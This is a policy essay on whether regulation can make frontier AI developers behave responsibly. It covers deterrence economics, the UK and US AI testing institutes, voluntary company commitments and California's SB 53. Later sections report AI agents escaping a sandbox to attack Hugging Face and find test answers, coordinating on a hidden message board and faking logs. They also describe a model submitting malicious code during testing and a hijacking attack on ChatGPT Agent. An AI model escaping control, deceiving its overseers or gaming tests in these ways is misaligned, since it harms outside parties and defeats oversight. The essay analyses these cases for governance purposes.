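# Whether Regulation Can Make AI Developers Behave Responsibly, and Why an Oversight Office Is Not Enough

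## The argument that an office is not enough, and how enforcement is supposed to work

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Laws that single out these companies identify them by the computing power used in training, or by the company's revenue or spending. Several governments now have an oversight office, a public body that monitors AI developers. Britain has its AI Security Institute, the European Union has its AI Office, and legislators in the United States have proposed others. The offices' powers vary widely, from fining a company a share of its worldwide revenue to only asking to see a model, which the company can refuse.

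It is tempting to treat the founding of such an office as the moment when a country starts to regulate AI. The argument against stopping there has four steps:

1. How careful a developer is depends on what it knows about the danger, what it is able to do about it, and what carelessness would cost it.
2. An office that neither builds nor runs the models can change those things only by moving information, giving orders or imposing penalties.
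3. A legislature can create an office and leave out the powers to do any of this.
4. So creating the office does not, by itself, make the developer careful.

Critics of the conclusion will probably dispute the premise about how an office works, because offices also persuade companies by publishing advice and lending some prestige to those that cooperate. The premise already covers persuasion, since advice is a kind of information and lost prestige is a kind of cost. But persuasion works only as far as the company allows. If a company's managers would have taken care anyway because they think it right, the office is not the reason for the company's good conduct.

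Enforcement still needs some kind of office, even though an office alone is not enough. Somebody has to read the reports, carry out the inspections and sign the stop order (a binding order to halt training, internal use, release or sale).

An office also needs people to use the powers a statute gives it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect factories and fine their owners. Its internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2021), found that the agency's monitoring, its enforcement actions and the money these brought in all generally declined between fiscal years 2007 and 2018. Shrinking enforcement resources were a primary cause, though choices by the agency's leaders also affected the trend. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that AI rules risk becoming "window dressing" if they ignore what technology and government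 agencies can actually do. The paper also advises against a new AI super-agency, so not everyone who doubts the office wants a stronger one.

### Following the rules and taking care

A developer can comply with every written rule without behaving responsibly, which means taking the precautions that the risk calls for, whether or not a rule requires them. Suppose a law obliges developers to publish a safety plan, test each model before releasing it to the public, and report serious accidents within fifteen days. A company does all of this on time. But it also uses an untested model internally, with access to the company's servers and the code of its next model, and its engineers switch off the monitoring software because it slows their work. The company is taking a reckless risk but has broken no rule, because the law requires testing only before public release.

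Better drafting would close that particular gap, but others would remain. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), in which even the best rule the regulator can write falls short. In the model, each company spends an amount *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, which would do harm *h* that depends on the company. The best level of care minimizes the total of spending on care and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, so more dangerous companies should spend more. The regulator knows how danger varies across the industry but cannot tell which company is which, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the one that would suit a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend more than they should, and the most dangerous ones may lawfully spend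 less than they should.

An invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, shows how large the gap can get. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is a company's spending on safety, so a company that spends nothing is certain to have one. Nine companies could each cause 100 in harm, and a tenth could cause 8,100. The ideal spending is 9 for each of the nine and 89 for the tenth. The average potential harm is 900, which gives a common standard of 29. If the tenth company meets that standard, it is still three times as likely to have an accident as it should be. The regulator could do better only by finding out which company is the dangerous one.

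### Six questions to ask of any office

What an office can achieve depends on what it can find out and what it can do in response. Six questions cover most of this.

1. What is the office told? The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, expected enforcement to become easier as more information reached regulators. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) quotes the analyst Alex Engler, who found that many agencies could not oblige companies to keep their data, code and models, or to hand them over.
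2. Can it look for itself? A company's report covers only what the company noticed and chose to write down. Official records can mislead as well. In pollution statistics "compliant" usually means that nobody has shown otherwise. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.
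3. Does it understand what it sees? When Guha and colleagues wrote, shortly after the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, they judged that no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI systems.
4. Can it order a stop? The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until it approves it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, regards this control over market entry as the "big stick" behind the FDA's effectiveness, and found only haphazard equivalents for AI.
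5. What does defiance cost? For the largest technology firms, in the AI Now Institute's judgment, penalties from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission come to "little more than a budget line".
6. Is it independent? By one 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites, fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use them. Arrangements like this invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

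### What a violation has to cost

Deterrence means making a violation cost more, on average, than it gains. The standard theory goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. In the reprint, Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *f* for the punishment in money terms, *p* for the chance of conviction and *U* for the value the offender places on a given income. The expected value of offending is then:

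*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this shrinks to *Y* − *p* × *f*. Heyes gives the version for a regulated firm facing random inspections, which complies if and only if:

cost of complying ≤ probability of inspection × fine

This treats every inspection as successful. Where inspectors can miss things, the probability that matters is the probability of detection.

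A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue could save $200 million by skipping a safeguard, such as a long round of testing by outside experts. If the penalty is $1 million, the company skips the safeguard even when it is certain to be caught, because it still saves $199 million overall. If the penalty is 3% of revenue, or $900 million, the company complies once it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 22% (200/900). Real AI laws contain penalties of both kinds.

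The gain from a violation is easy to underestimate. If skipping the tests also brings the model to market a month before a rival's, and that month is worth $500 million, the developer gains $700 million in total. The same $900 million penalty then deters only if the chance of detection is above 78%. The size of the penalty also depends on how the law counts violations. At $1 million for each day, a penalty would take 200 days to match the original $200 million saving.

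Because the chance of being caught and the size of the fine multiply, a very large fine can in principle make up for very rare inspection. Becker argued that since catching offenders costs public money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment, provided offenders are indifferent to risk. Applied to AI, that would mean a few officials and a very large maximum fine. But at a detection rate of 2%, deterring the $200 million violation would require a $10 billion penalty, and fines are limited by legislatures, courts and how much companies can pay. It is also unclear whether companies respond equally to the chance of being caught and the size of the fine. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, describes the earlier evidence on which deters more as mixed.

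Another weakness of a large flat fine is that it doesn't grow with the violation, so it gives a company that has already decided to break a rule no reason to limit how badly it does so. If a developer has accepted the risk of a $900 million fine for skipping one test, the fine gives it no reason to run the rest.

Companies can also make violations harder to detect. Heyes describes "sanitized areas", harmless and idle parts of a plant that make an inspector more likely to look in the wrong place. In a model of this behavior, more frequent inspections lead firms to hide more, while more thorough inspections lead them to use equipment that is easier to inspect. An office with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few deep inspections than with many shallow ones. Firms can also hire lawyers to reduce their fines.

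When a law relies on companies to report their own failures, too harsh a fine for the underlying failure leads companies to keep quiet, and the failure goes unrepaired. The law can offer a discount to those that come forward, but *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts for self-reporting, or for having a compliance programme, can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. The paper also finds that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, including enforcement aimed at the managers themselves. A penalty that seems large enough for the company may have little effect on the person who decides whether to run the tests.

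Even an experienced regulator with inspectors and the power to fine can leave many companies better off for having broken the law. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson examined all civil cases under the US Clean Air Act that involved stationary sources such as factories. On conservative assumptions, the violation was profitable even after the fine in 36% of them. Larger violations were more profitable, and almost every large one made money. The EPA's stated policy was to remove the economic benefit of breaking the law, but that would have required total penalties four times as high. The EPA had legal authority to impose a larger penalty in every profitable case.

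### Why firms often comply anyway

The economist Winston Harrington argued in 1988 that American polluters often complied with environmental rules despite weak enforcement, whereas companies concerned only with money would have broken them nearly all the time. *Regulatory Dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, restates the puzzle: the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty when it did was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still complied a significant part of the time. Connecticut was typical. By Heyes's account of Harrington's figures, the state had about 800 known violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which works out to less than six dollars per known violation.

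Harrington's explanation is that a regulator can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms according to their record. Suppose complying costs a firm 15 a year, the maximum fine is 10, and inspectors come every year. If the regulator fines every violation, every firm violates, because 10 is less than 15. Suppose instead that the regulator keeps a good list and a bad list. A firm on the good list that violates is not fined but moves to the bad list. A firm on the bad list pays the full fine for each violation and returns to the good list after a year of compliance. Over two years, a firm on the bad list pays 20 if it keeps violating, but only 15 if it complies the first year and violates the second. It therefore complies every second year, and the regulator never collects a fine. Heyes and Rickman get a similar result for a firm with two plants, where the regulator overlooks violations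 at one in return for compliance at the other.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning accounted for the difference. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have put more weight on social norms and on corporate cultures that encourage compliance.

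The puzzle may be smaller than it looks. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined enforcement in Norway, where inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. Serious violations nevertheless seemed rare. The authorities were lax about minor violations, which were common, but they credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious ones, and firms mostly avoided those, much as Becker would have predicted. The General Accounting Office's 3% estimate is another reason to distrust high official compliance rates.

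Harrington's result gives little support to the case for a weak AI office. His mechanism needs repeated inspections and a harsher regime for firms with bad records, and even when it works, the firm in the example breaks the rule half the time. That may be tolerable for chimney smoke, but it would not be for a violation that could do irreversible damage the first time. Norms may well restrain some AI developers, perhaps most, but an office that relies on norms has no way to act against a developer who ignores them.

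### The ladder of sanctions

A regulator with a single drastic power may be hardly better off than one with none. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) give the example of an agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air. The public would not accept that except after an extraordinary offence, so broadcasters can discount the threat in ordinary cases. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions instead. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if that fails, moves to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. This gives the regulator a proportionate response that it could actually use each time a company becomes more defiant. Most cases end at the persuasion stage because both sides know the regulator can escalate.

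Part of their case rests on Braithwaite's observations of coal mine and nursing home inspections, where he found that people within a company rarely all want the same thing. Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Friendly inspectors heard more of this than stern ones. But some of the people who talked did so partly because they feared punishment themselves, and that motive disappears if the agency never punishes anybody. Safety researchers at an AI developer could be in much the same position as the mine safety directors, and an inspector's demand could help them prevail over colleagues who want to ship.

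The ladder suits regulators who deal repeatedly with the same firms over problems the firms can fix. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a company that cares only about profit, and that irrational offenders call for sanctions that remove their ability to do harm, such as the loss of a licence. Gradual escalation has also proved difficult in many respects to put into practice, though Braithwaite lists later research in its favour, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. The obvious difficulty with frontier AI is time, because a developer about to release a model that can help people make weapons may do so before a regulator can send a warning letter and then impose a fine. An AI office that worked by escalation would still need the power to go straight to a stop order in an emergency.

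### When the company cannot pay

Fines and lawsuits come after the fact, and they deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983, published 1984) compares liability, the duty to pay for harm done, with safety rules that apply before harm occurs. He argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anybody would sue, and what each system costs to run.

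His formal model shows the effect of the second and third. A company that expects lawsuits minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is everything the company owns, so it ignores any harm beyond *y*. The invented company that could do $8.1 billion of harm ought to spend $89 million on care. If its assets are $900 million and a lawsuit is certain, it spends $29 million. With the same assets, it spends $14 million if victims sue only one time in four, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. Shavell notes that the potential for harm is often great in relation to assets "even if the party is a large firm". An engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid could exceed the assets of any AI developer. Companies can also make the problem worse on purpose. Heyes reports that American firms moved their most hazardous work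 into subsidiaries with few assets.

A regulator's fines are also limited by what a company can pay. When the possible harm is larger than the company, raising the maximum fine eventually stops helping, and the regulator has to prevent the harm through standards, inspections and orders to stop. However, developers usually understand their models better than officials do, which Shavell counts in favour of liability because it leaves decisions about care to the people with the information. He concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally best. Rules set a minimum level of care, and the prospect of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, safety depends on the rules alone. This seems to be true of the worst AI accidents, which is worrying because a regulator is also likely to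 understand those least.

### The case for starting with weak rules

Some people who accept all of this still support weak regulation, even some who want governments to ban the most dangerous AI development outright. They think mandatory testing is worth having for its small chance of catching a catastrophic flaw, but they expect more from disclosure. If developers must publish test results and employees who speak out have legal protection, the public and legislators are more likely to learn of alarming model behavior before it kills anyone. Weak rules would also save time if a government later decided to halt dangerous training, because it would already have an office that knows which developers are capable of it and employs people who can read a test report.

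Whether weak rules lead to strong ones is much less certain. Some small regulations later grew, but not all did, and where strong rules followed, a change in public opinion may have produced both the weak rules and the strong ones. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, and some results suggest it makes them less likely. A weak law can also let opponents of a stronger one argue that rules already exist. If companies must publish a safety plan and follow it, they might write plans that commit them to very little.

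Supporters of weak rules do not claim that an office is enough, so the disagreement is mostly about order and timing. Their best case is a modest bill that isn't competing with a better one, because supporting it gives up almost nothing. Their argument is weakest where it relies on a warning arriving in time. Models are getting better at detecting tests, which makes reassuring results harder to trust, and incident reports help only if a smaller accident comes before the large one and somebody notices it. If the office learns of a dangerous model but has no power to stop it, the legislature has to pass a new law first, and the value of the warning depends on how long that takes.

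## Government testing institutes without legal powers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ people who can find dangerous flaws in AI models, but neither can force a company to hand over its models. Their record gives some idea of how much an office can achieve through expertise and persuasion alone.

### How the institutes get hold of models

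The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million, and made it a permanent institute that November, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Narayan said the institute's jobs are to study what the most advanced systems can do, to work with developers on security before release, and to ground government policy in independent evidence. These jobs do not include regulating companies. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's later statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Its annual budget in 2025 was about £66 million.

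The Biden administration also announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It started much smaller than the British institute, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness.

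Both institutes get access to models by agreement with the companies that develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. The company usually keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers send questions and tasks to it. Sometimes the company also provides a version with the safeguards switched off, so that the testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards.

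A company that refuses to let an institute test its model pays no fine and can release the model on schedule. It may get some bad press, and it gives up free help from people who can consult the intelligence services about weapons and hacking. In Heyes's formula for when a firm complies, the fine here is zero, so a company will share a model only when the help is worth more to it than the delay and exposure. Institutes can therefore expect good access when a test is quick and useful, and poor access when it might delay a valuable launch.

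### What the tests have found

The institutes have done useful work without legal powers. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them in late 2024, and published the results.

The clearest example of a repair involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), CAISI's testers found two security holes that at first looked harmless because of the product's other defences. When the testers combined the holes with a trick that hijacks the AI model itself, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British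 institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic has also reported that it rebuilt part of its safeguards because of the two institutes' attacks on them.

These safety gains are real and did not require a statute. But OpenAI had good reason to want the holes closed, since customers would not keep using an agent that let strangers into their accounts. Neither company's account describes an institute persuading it to give up a launch it wanted.

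The tests also inform ministers. In May 2026, by Narayan's account, the British institute published test results showing that the length of the hacking tasks a leading model could reliably finish had been doubling every five months, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that pace. Later in the year two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). At the end of November the institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). By then, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof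 they will work for more powerful systems. The institute can give the kind of early warning that supporters of weak rules hope for, but somebody else has to act on it.

Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, while the British institute was testing an Anthropic model with internet access, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. Narayan told Parliament that the institute was adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

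### Late tests and refused tests

Voluntary access was patchy from the start. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after release. Testing at that stage can still find flaws, but by then people who want to misuse the model can already use it.

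A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes one reason it gave, "because they're American companies", and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports another, to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The companies did not object, according to Politico, as cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined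 to submit a model.

The administration dropped its request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British ministers negotiated with the companies and Washington during those weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

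This episode complicates the argument that only legal powers change what companies do, because the White House got its way with a request. But a national government can reward or punish a company in many ways that a research institute can't, and here the White House used its influence to reduce testing. The British institute had no legal claim to counter the American request, so it lost when its partners had to choose between the two governments.

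### What changed in law in 2026

Neither institute gained a power to compel companies in 2026.

In the United States, a planned government review of the strongest models became a set of voluntary tests. President Trump had ordered work on them in June. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the details were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The tests measure a model's hacking ability but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The official who announced them did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

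The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy needlessly weakens a voluntary scheme. If a company can skip a test without legal consequences, the risk of embarrassment is one of the few pressures left, and nobody can embarrass a company for failing a test when the pass mark and results are both unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

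The administration was willing to intervene in other ways. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Control over a developer's customers is a considerable power, but it does not establish which precautions the developer must take. If officials decide case by case, a company may gain more by lobbying them than by improving its safeguards.

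Britain came closer to legislating. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that wanted to lead on regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a law on protecting essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest aim, to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to consultation and secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act).

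Critics read the same text much more broadly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish companies that refuse. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Smith also objected that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine the clause.

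These readings are compatible because the clause leaves the details to later rules, which ministers could make narrow or broad. Either way, the clause would give powers to the government, and at the end of November the AI Security Institute still described itself as a research organisation within a government department.

A general duty to test frontier models looked less likely by December. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. But Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on 6 December that such testing should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. The prime minister preferred an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

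### How companies kept their promises

If companies reliably did what they had promised, the lack of legal powers would matter less. There have been enough promises to check.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scheme based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores for protecting model weights were particularly low, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

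The method counts a lack of disclosure as failure, so a company that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it gets no marks for it. This is a little unfair for model weights, because publishing how they are protected can help someone steal them. The scores are better evidence of what companies have shown than of what they have done, though an office without inspectors can't tell the difference either.

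The second set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable. In 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Most signatories, including nearly all the best-known developers, had therefore published one.

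The companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. This was the most valuable commitment, and it has weakened the most. The 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but anyone can check its finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and withdrew the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026.

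The companies' reasoning makes some sense. A developer that pauses alone takes all the losses, and if its rivals carry on, the world may be hardly any safer. It could even be less safe if the most careful company falls behind. But a voluntary promise to pause is therefore weakest when several companies are close together and would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when a pause is most likely to matter. A developer that wants to stop, but only if the others do too, has a reason to welcome a law that binds all of them.

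### A partner or a policeman

The main defence of the voluntary approach is that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials in London fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Reynolds put the worry more broadly, saying that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step.

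Lacking legal powers may help testers get information from companies. In the work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the British testers versions of its models with protections removed and let them see the internal reasoning of its safety monitor. A company's lawyers would probably not volunteer that access to an agency that might fine the company over the findings. It is also much harder for a statute to make engineers say where they think a model is weak than to make the company hand the model over.

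However, a company can deny the institute early access to a model without losing sales, whereas keeping the product off the British market would mean giving up its British revenue. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, relies on this difference when he argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Suppose a month's head start on a rival is worth $500 million worldwide and Britain accounts for 4% of that. A testing requirement that delayed only the British launch by a month would then cost the developer about $20 million, which most companies would rather pay than leave the country for good.

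The figures on delays are not very alarming either. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The European Commission has a legal right to request access to models, but other European laws may explain some of the four-percentage-point difference. Britain's 7% occurred without a law on frontier AI. Delays still matter, because the people who defend British hospitals and power stations want to use the newest models to find holes in their software before attackers do.

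A British sales rule would also have limited reach. It could hold back a launch in London but would do little about a dangerous model that a company was still training in California or using only inside its own offices. Reynolds has a point about the limits of what one country can do, but it applies as much to relying on the British institute as to a British law.

Friendliness does not guarantee access either. In September 2026 the institute lost some of its access, although it had not threatened anybody. Partnership and compulsion can also coexist. The mine inspectors in Braithwaite's research were friendly, and their agency could still punish. A government could give its testers no power to fine and let a separate regulator require tests. Companies would know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would probably be less candid than they are now. The government would have to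 decide whether a test that a company cannot call off is worth that loss.

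## California's reporting law and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

California, which has no testing institute of its own, relies on a law that requires developers to describe their precautions publicly and report serious incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to them.

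### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The company decides what to promise in its framework, but is then legally required to follow it.

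This gives legal force to promises like the ones companies made at Seoul. But the law still lets a developer change its framework, including by deleting a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The other duties mostly concern information:

- When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer has to include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
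- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
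- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is no violation.

Reports to the state go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The office must review incident reports from developers and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, demand more documents or order anyone to stop. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

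The law also bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

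That protection is strong, but "covered" employees are only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the models and notices something alarming would probably have to rely on older, more general law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also removed contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside companies that evaluate models aren't protected from retaliation either.

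Within six weeks, a watchdog group had publicly accused OpenAI of violating the new law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Outsiders could make the accusation because the commitments were public, which is a point in favor of disclosure, but they could not sue over it themselves.

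### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered its systems in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's account of the incident. The company was measuring how good its models were at hacking and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. One of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

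Around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

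### Why no report was due

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

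OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law's provisions on loss of control and on model weights don't apply because there were no reports of injuries from the attack.

The provision on catastrophic risk fits the incident better, but the damage reported at Hugging Face is far below its threshold. The definition specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, both of which happened here. However, the risk must also be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

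This leaves deception, which is the closest call. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it did not plan for them to fake logs while attacking a real company. So the exclusion probably does not settle the matter, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

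The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test were nowhere near killing 50 people. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents hiding their actions while attacking outside computers is what an early warning of a catastrophe would look like. SB 53 does not define how much added risk is material, and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies.

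State officials agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, outside investigators published findings about the agents' behavior that were a good reason to look at the deception provision again. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but losing control of hundreds of agents is not a routine cybersecurity incident.

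Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. If no reports arrive, officials can't tell whether there were no reportable incidents or companies failed to report them, and the Office of Emergency Services has no authority to check.

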